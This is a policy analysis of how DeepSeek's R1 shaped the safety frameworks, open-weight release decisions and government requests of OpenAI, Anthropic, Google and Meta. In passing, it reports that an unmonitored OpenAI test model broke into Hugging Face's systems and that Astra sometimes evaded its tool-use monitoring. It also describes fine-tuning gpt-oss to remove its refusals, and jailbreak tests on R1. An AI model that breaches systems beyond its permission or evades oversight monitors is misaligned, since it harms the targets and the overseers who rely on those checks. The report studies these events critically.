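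By autumn 2026, OpenAI may have had grounds to consider using its clause for cybersecurity. It released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Barry's estimate of the lag in computer security implies that an open-weight model would have reached a similar level in August or September, which fits the October report on GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox. OpenAI announced no adjustment under the clause, and was adding cybersecurity safeguards at the time.

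### The dispute over matching rivals

The case for competitor clauses is that one developer's restraint achieves little once a danger is public. If a free model will answer a dangerous question, another company's refusal stops only attackers who do not know about the free model or cannot run it. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that the checks on its 2026 model Astra would sometimes slow or stop ordinary work, including work to defend computer systems. A developer that keeps strict rules after they have stopped reducing harm hinders its users for no benefit, and may lose customers to a less careful company.

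Critics answer that each developer can point to another to justify lowering its standards, so they all fall. Suppose three companies' models refuse 90%, 80% and 10% of dangerous requests. If each company only has to do better than the worst one, the first two can drop to just over 10%. OpenAI's condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this. But each company would judge its own change separately, against a level of risk that the others' changes had already raised, so several changes could each look harmless and still add up to a large increase in risk.

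Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn in response to OpenAI's revision that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused the companies of racing to build uncontrollable AI even as they admitted the risks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause showed that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone".

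In the framework, published the day before the article, OpenAI wrote that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". That is a fair reply to the criticism that the clause lets OpenAI copy its least careful rival. It does not address the concerns that OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions, and that the promise requires little of OpenAI if the rival has almost no safeguards.

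The critics also compare the clause with an unconditional promise, which no developer can really offer because a company can rewrite its own framework at any time. Anthropic, for example, removed its promise to pause by revising its policy and never used its competitor clause. A clause that requires a public announcement at least makes it harder to lower standards in secret.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

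Anthropic changed its policy twice in the months after R1, and its list of changes for those revisions does not mention the competitor clause. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May it narrowed one of its security standards.

The large change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old system as a set of capability levels, each with the safeguards Anthropic needed to keep risk acceptable.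 The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest measures are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For example, Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against its models helping people with basic training make known biological weapons. For models that could replace a whole team of AI researchers, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not misuse or steal them. Anthropic itself promises only to work towards that standard.

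Anthropic gave competition as one of the main reasons for easing its safety restrictions. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the policy, it argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for a future problem and not responding to any particular release.

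Anthropic's reasoning is close to what Amodei told ChinaTalk about near-equal rivals after R1. But Anthropic made the revision 13 months later, after a year of frequent releases by OpenAI and Google, and did not name any rival in it. R1 was an early example of the problem Anthropic described, and was probably a small part of the reason for the change.

People also disagreed about how much Anthropic had changed. The company wrote that its previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That overstates how strict the old policy was, since the footnote of October 2024 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards, though only if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to. A commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* nevertheless recalled that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitment as depending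 on other companies, and called the shift to a conditional one "massive". The commenter is right about the size of the change, because the new policy lets Anthropic go ahead without meeting the strictest standards even if no rival has yet done so.

Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers saw this as a broken promise, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. This is a slightly different version of the critics' prediction about competitor clauses, in which one developer's retreat gives the others an excuse to do the same.

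Anthropic accepted some new duties in return. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it believes AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its rivals would cause the danger anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this argument is a major part of the justification, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. These rules are stricter than the old footnote and than OpenAI's clause on who must approve the decision.

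Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also introduced an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Some of them raise standards, such as a commitment to make a significant effort to match a rival that adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost.

Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if Anthropic has a clear lead and no rival will soon have such a model, or if every rival that has or will soon have one can show strong safety measures. A company like DeepSeek could rule out both conditions by being only a few months behind and publishing no convincing safety case. While open-weight models stay this close to the frontier, these promises may rarely apply. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it might still pause in other situations, but it is not obliged to.

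### The frameworks in late 2026

The latest version of Anthropic's safety framework, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and kept the main features of the February rewrite. It loosened one rule on internal disclosure, so that Anthropic must now show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, where it had previously promised them to all staff with ordinary clearance. An earlier update had given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report.

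New laws in California and the European Union led OpenAI to partly restore persuasion to its written policies, after it had dropped the subject from its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with those laws, and it lists "harmful manipulation", including interference in elections, among the risks it covers. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

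In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. Separately, OpenAI found on 7 August that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which would make it the first model at that level.

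On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which added about 20% to the cost of the monitored computing. OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to reflect these safeguards.

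Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It restarted the large run on 28 August, announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Some smaller-scale work had continued while the large run was paused, so this slowdown fell short of the full halt that the rule seems to require. OpenAI could answer that it had put the stronger safeguards in place by the time it reached a firm conclusion about the model.

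OpenAI did not use its competitor clause to release Astra. It argued that its own safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protection against jailbreaks and monitoring of the model whenever it uses tools, though it also reports that Astra could sometimes evade that monitoring when testers told it to try. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current practice, from isolating models during research to monitoring them after release. OpenAI had tightened these measures because of what its own models could do, when its competitors were closer than before R1.

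## Did R1 change developers' willingness to publish model weights?

R1 helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019, though that model was weaker than OpenAI's best. Meta had published the weights of its leading models before R1 but had stopped doing so by 2026. Google's and Anthropic's practices changed little. By October 2026, all four companies were keeping the weights of their strongest models private.

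| Developer | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019 | gpt-oss in August 2025; strongest models closed |
| Meta | Llama models published from 2023 | Llama 4 published in April 2025; Muse Spark closed in April 2026; one version of it published in October 2026; strongest model closed |
| Google | Gemini closed; smaller Gemma models published from 2024 | The same |
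| Anthropic | All models closed | The same |

### OpenAI's reasons for keeping weights closed

OpenAI had given both safety and commercial reasons for withholding its weights. In February 2019, it held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It published the weights that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020, it offered GPT-3 only through an online service, saying that the income would pay for research, that few organisations could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. When it withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety.

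R1 weakened the commercial reasons for withholding model weights more than the safety reason. Companies such as Microsoft hosted R1 for customers who could not run it themselves, and a free model that matched o1 in mathematics made it harder to charge for that ability. But a developer still could not take a published model back from someone who misused it.

### "The wrong side of history"

On 31 January 2025, 11 days after R1's release, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing its research. Altman said he was in favour and that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy. "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here," he wrote. He also said that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that it was not the company's highest priority, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

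Altman did not mention DeepSeek in that answer, although he discussed it elsewhere in the session. He was also giving a personal opinion, which did not commit OpenAI to anything. But at the end of March he announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model within months. In June he postponed it to later in the summer, saying the researchers had achieved something unexpected. In July he delayed it again for more safety tests, because a developer cannot take back an open model after releasing it, as Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* explains.

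OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use with few restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-5 two days later but did not publish its weights. Goldman (2025) wrote in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company was still keeping "its most valuable IP under wraps".

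Later that month, Altman told CNBC that without a release from OpenAI, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He called this a major factor in the decision, though not the only one. The release therefore meets all three tests for a response to R1. It came after R1, Altman gave Chinese open models as a reason, and OpenAI published weights of a kind it had withheld for more than five years. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K2 were also popular by then, so R1 was only one of the Chinese models that contributed to the decision.

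Competing with China and protecting market share are hard to separate as motives for OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, because a programmer who builds on a Chinese model is also a customer OpenAI may lose. The US government's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called for leading American open models and said they had geostrategic value, but left each developer to decide what to publish. The plan cannot have prompted gpt-oss, because Altman had announced it almost four months earlier.

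### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. Google and Meta had assessed some earlier open-weight models by how often the published version refused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. It assumes that the attacker has technical experts and at least $1 million worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

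The OpenAI researchers first rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained versions of it further in biology, with web search, and in computer security, with practice challenges. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

In biology, the extra training clearly improved the model's performance, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four main tests and lower on the other three. It did well on written questions but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

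The training raised the model's score on professional-level computer security challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as using time badly or stopping too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for faults, but they would probably attract attention on a live system.

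OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biology material from the model's original training data, but this seems to have had little effect. After similar training to stop it refusing, o4-mini did about as well in biology as the model did, even though its biology data had not been reduced in the same way.

### How the results supported publication

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results entered the decision. The reasoning had four steps:

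1. **Assume that the safeguards will fail.** OpenAI could not recall the weights, so it tested what an attacker could turn the model into as well as the version it planned to publish.
2. **Check the absolute risk.** OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model stayed below the Preparedness Framework's High level in biology and cybersecurity.
3. **Compare it with what is already available.** The researchers ran biology tests on DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and a Qwen model. On most tests, at least one of them scored at or near gpt-oss's level.
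4. **Estimate the added risk.** Attackers could already download models of similar ability, so OpenAI judged that publishing another would add little danger.

DeepSeek's update of R1 was therefore part of the evidence for publishing an American model. Without strong Chinese open-weight models, gpt-oss would have been further ahead of the models people could already download, and the marginal risk of releasing it would have looked larger. But OpenAI did not use these models to justify releasing a dangerous one. It had found that gpt-oss itself was below the High level, so it did not need the competitor clause in its framework.

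The conclusion about absolute risk was less certain in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged o3 below the High level, but in July 2025 it treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The retrained gpt-oss was about as capable as o3, so it may have been only slightly below High. A determined attacker might also do better than OpenAI's researchers, who acknowledged using fairly small sets of training examples and simple tools.

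The comparison with Chinese models is also limited because the researchers did not retrain them in the same way as gpt-oss. Other models scored at or near the version of gpt-oss that had no extra training or web browsing, but the retrained version was generally the most capable open-weight model in the study. Retraining the Chinese models too would probably have narrowed that gap, but nobody tested this.

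Test scores also don't measure how easily people can use a model. OpenAI designed gpt-oss to run efficiently on consumer hardware, whereas R1 has more than five times as many parameters as the larger gpt-oss model. If two models give equally dangerous advice, the one that more people can run adds more risk. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of use as a factor they did not measure.

The main danger of judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases add up. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous when it scores 30 points above today's best open-weight model on some test, and each new release scores 4 points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, but the eighth release passes the danger level. If four developers each publish two models a year, that takes one year. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider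 absolute risk too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The study was still a stricter test than other developers had made public. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, wrote that when Meta or DeepSeek published weights, "they don't stop to ask in any way visible to us" what malicious retraining could do. After R1, OpenAI became more willing to publish weights but also raised its standard of testing before publication. It published mainly for competitive reasons, though safety concerns determined how it tested the model and contributed to the delay.

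The same method would probably rule out publishing the weights of OpenAI's strongest models of 2026. Its model Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity that September, and OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Wallace and colleagues predicted in 2025 that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High level, and that publishing them safely would then require new methods, such as ways to prevent retraining for certain tasks.

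### Meta closes its best models

Meta had commercial reasons to publish weights before R1. In a 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta needed access to the best technology without "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. Meta earned most of its money from advertising, so it stood to lose less revenue by giving away models than OpenAI did. Meta continued to publish weights after R1, including those of Llama 4 in April 2025.

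Zuckerberg sounded more cautious in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. The letter does not mention DeepSeek or China. Meta had already shown some of this caution in its safety framework of February 2025, which ruled out releasing models that gave significant help towards a catastrophe.

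In April 2026, Meta kept the weights of its new model, Muse Spark, private. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the model was even less accessible than rivals' paid ones, because Meta used it mainly in its own products and offered outside access only to selected partners. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Safety concerns alone do not explain such narrow access, since Meta could have sold access more widely without publishing the weights. The decision came almost 15 months after R1. If competition from DeepSeek had been the main influence, Meta would have had more reason to publish the model than to close it.

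### Meta publishes weights again

On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg announced a partial return to open weights. Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. In an accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called "balance of power" the "foundation of safety". He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralised control than about the specific risks other people were discussing.

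Zuckerberg's safety argument for publishing weights concerns the danger that one company or government will dominate, which is different from the dangers OpenAI tested for. Wide access makes such dominance harder, but it also makes dangerous abilities available to more people. The argument therefore leaves open how much harm someone could do with a particular model, which was the question in OpenAI's study. Meta did add one check by giving its independent board the power to approve safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them.

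Competition with China was a more explicit motive for Meta in 2026 than it had been a year earlier. According to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), Zuckerberg presented American open models as a way to challenge those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. He opposed restricting access to foreign models and asked the government to remove obstacles for American ones instead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government had recently considered and rejected a ban. On the general index that Mozilla used in September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

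Nolan also suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Publishing weights was a way to attract developers without having the best model.

Meta kept its promise after 66 days, publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms the version number. Meta had already released a newer version, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September without deciding whether to publish its weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. It had also launched Muse Wonder, a newer and more advanced model that it kept closed.

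Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, but it can run on two linked Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This makes OpenAI's 2020 argument that few organisations could run a large model much weaker. Developers also cannot monitor people who run a model at home.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reported that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report later. The delay matters more for an open-weight model than a closed one, because Meta cannot withdraw the weights if outsiders find a serious problem in the report. The announcement also does not describe any attempt to retrain the model for dangerous tasks, which was central to OpenAI's study.

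Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said Meta generally kept its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta published no performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders cannot judge how much security mattered in the decision to keep it closed. That decision is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous for rivals to keep their most powerful models secret.

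Wang wanted the centre of open AI development to remain in the United States, but he expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomed that. He was therefore competing for influence over which models people build on rather than trying to keep the technology from China. The licence also suggests a commercial motive, since it lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use.

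Kitson also connects the release with exemptions for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act. This explanation is weaker because the exemptions do not cover models that pose systemic risks, and Constantin notes that frontier models are likely to fall into that category.

The evidence suggests that market share was Meta's most consistent motive. It explains why Meta published Llama when it wanted to avoid depending on rivals, and why it later gave away an older version of Muse Spark while keeping its most advanced model closed. Competition with China became a prominent reason in 2026, but by then Moonshot was as much a concern as DeepSeek, and R1 was more than a year and a half old.

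### Google and Anthropic

Google had settled on a similar division before R1 and kept it afterward. It kept its Gemini models closed and, from February 2024, published the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models built with the same research. Gemma lets programmers start using Google's technology for free without Google giving away the models it sells, which fits a commercial motive better than a response to DeepSeek.

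Anthropic also kept its policy of not publishing weights for its Claude models. Soon after R1's release, Amodei had dismissed open weights as mostly "a red herring". Anthropic's safety framework gives a clearer reason for the policy. It requires the company to protect its more dangerous models from theft, which would be pointless if it published their weights. But that reason does not apply to older Claude models that Anthropic itself considered to have no dangerous abilities. Keeping those models closed protects Anthropic's business, which depends on selling access to Claude.

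## Did R1 change what developers asked governments for?

R1 changed developers' arguments more than their requests. OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws a week before the release, and in March 2025 it asked again, citing DeepSeek as an added reason. Meta also added DeepSeek to its existing arguments against limits on open-weight models. Anthropic's requests changed more, from published safety policies towards government testing and chip controls, though the new administration probably explains part of that change.

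In February 2025 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered, with a deadline of 15 March. All four companies responded within about two weeks of each other, so their requests are easy to compare. Just Security lists think tanks, publishers and business groups among the other respondents.

### OpenAI a week before R1

OpenAI's *AI in America*, known as the Economic Blueprint, came out on 13 January 2025, a week before R1. It described AI as "a race America can and must win". It estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and warned that the money would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States did not attract it.

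OpenAI's main request on regulation was that federal policy override state laws on national security risks for developers that volunteered to work with federal agencies. The agencies would also help test the developers' models for those risks and share intelligence about threats. OpenAI compared AI to the early car industry. It blamed Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which made someone walk ahead of every car, for stunting the industry there, and credited American officials with clearing the way for national roads.

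OpenAI still gave the states a "vital role" in the Blueprint, as places to try out uses of AI in schools and health care. It also called for a US-led coalition of countries to work towards shared safety standards, and for limits on exports of frontier models to hostile nations.

### OpenAI's letter after R1

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, signed the Blueprint's foreword and the company's submission of 13 March. Lehane (2025) wrote that R1 mattered more as a gauge of the competition with China than for its abilities, which were "at best on par with several US models". He said DeepSeek showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

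| Subject | January 2025 | March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules on frontier models | Preemption for companies that volunteer for federal testing | The same, with wider protection from liability | Mostly unchanged |
| Investment in data centres | Money will go to Chinese-backed projects if the US does not attract it | The same | Unchanged |
| Other state AI laws | A patchwork, but states have a vital role | An advantage for China | Stronger |
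| American models abroad | Limits on exports to hostile nations | No access for China and countries aligned with it | Stronger |
| International safety standards | A US-led coalition to develop them | Encourage "pro-growth" policies | Weaker |
| Chip exports | No proposal on the AI Diffusion Rule | Keep the rule's three tiers, but put more countries in the top one | New |
| Chinese equipment and models | No ban | A possible ban in some data centres, and global bans on Huawei chips | New |

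Lehane said the proposals came from the Blueprint, except for those on copyright, which updated it. This fairly describes the request for preemption. The chip proposals were new partly because the AI Diffusion Rule was new. The Biden administration issued the rule, which sorted countries into three tiers of access to American chips, in the same week as the Blueprint. OpenAI would have had reason to comment on it even if DeepSeek had released nothing.

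The letter's timing and citations therefore fit a response to R1, but only parts of its substance do. The part most likely to be a response is the harder line on Chinese technology. Lehane compared DeepSeek with Huawei and warned against building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure, because the Chinese government could force the company to manipulate them. A month earlier, Altman had said he was happy to have another competitor.

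Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", but gave no evidence of subsidies or state ownership. He pointed out that Chinese law can require the company to hand over user data. That is a serious concern for users, but the requirement can apply to any company in China, including a privately owned one.

His evidence on safety was mixed too. He wrote that DeepSeek's models gave instructions for illegal activities more readily than other models, and linked to Cisco's jailbreak tests. In those tests, R1 did much worse than OpenAI's o1-preview but only a little worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

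R1 provides weak support for the request on state laws. Lehane argued that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. But no state had a law in force on the safety of frontier models when DeepSeek caught up, so such laws cannot have held its American rivals back. California's governor had vetoed the one bill Lehane named, SB 1047, in September 2024. State laws could still slow American developers in future, but Lehane did not estimate by how much, and the number of proposed bills does not measure this.

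The copyright request had even less to do with safety. OpenAI asked the government to protect its ability to train on copyrighted works as "fair use", which requires no permission or payment. If Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones could not, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google and Meta asked for similar protection in their own submissions. AI Progress (2025), a coalition whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, defended existing copyright law in a separate submission to the government.

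### What OpenAI proposed to ban

Several news reports made the proposed ban sound broader than it was. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*, OpenAI wanted to keep DeepSeek out of governments, the military and intelligence services. *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models* (Wiggers, 2025) described a ban on Chinese models in every country in the chip rule's top tier.

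The proposal was one of the listed security requirements that "could" apply to protect American technology in those countries' data centres. It covered Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and models that "violate user privacy and create security risks". Lehane did not ask the government to stop the public from using DeepSeek, and he did not call for a ban when he warned about critical infrastructure.

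It is unclear whether R1 would have fallen under the ban. Wiggers noted that "models" could refer to DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable models or both. The privacy argument applies only to the online service, which sends users' data to DeepSeek, although a hidden flaw in the weights would still be a risk for people running R1 on their own computers. Lehane's broadest proposed ban was on hardware. He separately asked the government to coordinate global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.

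### Anthropic before and after R1

Before R1, Anthropic had asked for more regulation than OpenAI had. *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, called on governments to act within 18 months. It proposed laws requiring developers to publish safety policies like Anthropic's own and risk evaluations for each new generation of models. The laws would also provide some way to check that the published statements were true. Anthropic preferred a federal law, which could preempt state laws, but wanted states to act if Congress was too slow.

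The company's submission of 6 March 2025 had a different emphasis. Anthropic (2025) organised its requests on national security around three subjects:

- **Testing.** The government should keep the AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, and build the staff, computing facilities and methods to assess any powerful model quickly, whether American or foreign.
- **Chips.** It should extend export controls to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale in China, make smuggling harder, and restrict exports of some model weights.
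- **Laboratory security.** Intelligence agencies should share information about threats with developers, and NIST should write stronger security standards for the computers that train and run models.

R1 was Anthropic's main example for the first of these. The company wrote that R1 had no directly dangerous abilities but had answered most of the company's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. It argued that the next such model might be more capable, and that the government would need to know soon after its release. This argument does not exaggerate what R1 could do. Testing can give officials time to prepare for the misuse of an open-weight model, even though the model cannot be recalled.

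The request about the H20 was related to how reasoning models are trained. The H20 is slower than Nvidia's best chips at the initial training of a model, but it is very good at generating text, which the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1 requires in large amounts. As this method spread, the H20 became more valuable than it had been when Nvidia introduced it in 2024. OpenAI's o1 had already shown that the method worked, so R1 was not the only reason to worry about the chip. A week after Anthropic's letter, Lehane suggested controls on chips for "large-scale inference and RL training", so OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on this point.

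Anthropic also wanted to tighten a part of the AI Diffusion Rule that let companies in middle-tier countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Thirty orders just below that limit would add up to the roughly 50,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly had. OpenAI proposed loosening the rule for most countries by moving them into the top tier and removing caps on how much computing power each could buy.

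The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also asked for better laboratory security, but it blamed competition among American companies. IFP (2025) argued that developers spend too little on security because they are "locked in a race with each other".

Anthropic left some of its October requests out of the March letter. It did not ask for a law requiring published safety policies or mention the states as a backstop. It wrote that the government should "encourage" companies to disclose more, and that testing should become compulsory if evidence showed critical risks to national security. The new administration explains this softer approach better than R1 does. Officials had asked for ideas to increase American dominance in AI, and a proposal for new regulation was unlikely to please them. R1, as a rival with weak safeguards, strengthened the case for binding rules.

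### Clark in Congress

Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, took the requests to Congress in testimony in June 2025 and written answers that September. He claimed that R1 had "temporarily" cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. The smaller lead made stronger export controls seem urgent, and "temporarily" suggested that they could still work. Without that word, the same numbers could support the conclusion that the existing controls had failed and new ones would fail too.

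Clark's evidence supported government testing better than it supported chip controls. Anthropic's results showed that R1 and its update lacked strong safeguards and were improving quickly on some dangerous tasks, which is a good reason for the government to test such models. But the argument for controls depends on how much of DeepSeek's remaining lag was due to a shortage of chips, which the results did not show.

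### Google and Meta

Google asked for much the same as OpenAI but did not mention DeepSeek. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the company wrote that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". It asked the government to preempt state laws on frontier models, make government safety evaluations voluntary, and oppose rules that would force developers to reveal trade secrets. It did not want developers held responsible when customers misuse their models. It also criticised the AI Diffusion Rule for burdening American cloud companies, which include Google.

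Google and OpenAI both asked for preemption, but only OpenAI tied the request to DeepSeek, so R1 cannot have been necessary for it. Google also asked for some safety work, including government evaluations for biological, nuclear and cybersecurity risks. It proposed that each developer's home government do this testing and that other countries accept the results.

Meta treated R1 mainly as a competing open-weight model. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists Meta's main requests as no restrictions on open models, more government use of them, and an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use. Meta warned that export controls on open models would let "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" set the world's standard, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

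Meta had made nearly the same argument before R1. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (November 2024), the company wrote that American open models should prevail over those from China. It had also told the Commerce Department that limits on open models would let other countries take the lead, according to The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*. R1 gave that warning a prominent example. But the controls Meta feared were hypothetical. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of some closed model weights but not open ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

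### How one model supported opposite requests

| Developer | Lesson drawn from DeepSeek | What it wanted most |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The American lead is shrinking | Preemption, fair use, and exports of American AI to more countries |
| Anthropic | A widely available model may lack safeguards | Government testing, tighter chip controls, laboratory security |
| Google | None stated | Preemption, limits on liability, lighter export controls |
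| Meta | China could set the standard for open models | No limits on open-weight models |

*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) noted that the companies all had strong views on the plan but wanted different things. Their requests differ because a narrow lead over China does not by itself imply any particular policy. If the main danger is that American companies fall behind, rules that slow them look harmful. If the main danger is a capable model with no safeguards, the government needs to be able to test models. If China's main weakness is a shortage of chips, export controls matter more than avoiding those rules or testing models.

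OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests conflicted less than their slogans did. Both companies wanted the government to test foreign models for hidden flaws, speed up permits for power plants, and use more AI in federal agencies. They disagreed over whether testing should ever be compulsory, whether states should be free to legislate, and how freely American chips and model weights should move abroad. R1 provided little evidence on the first two questions, since DeepSeek had not gained its position by escaping an American safety law.

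Critics saw the references to DeepSeek as an excuse. Platformer's writer, who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, argued that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of the company. The record from before R1 supports his argument on preemption and open models. He called it "absurd" to suggest that the United States would immediately lose if its companies had to pay for training data. He criticized Anthropic less harshly, but said it had hidden its safety concerns in the language of national security to make them easier to accept.

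Google's submission used the word "safety" once, and OpenAI's used it three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a line about defending American companies' interests abroad. Platformer had reported only one use in each. OpenAI had discussed safety standards at some length in the Blueprint two months earlier, so its language had changed more than its request for preemption.

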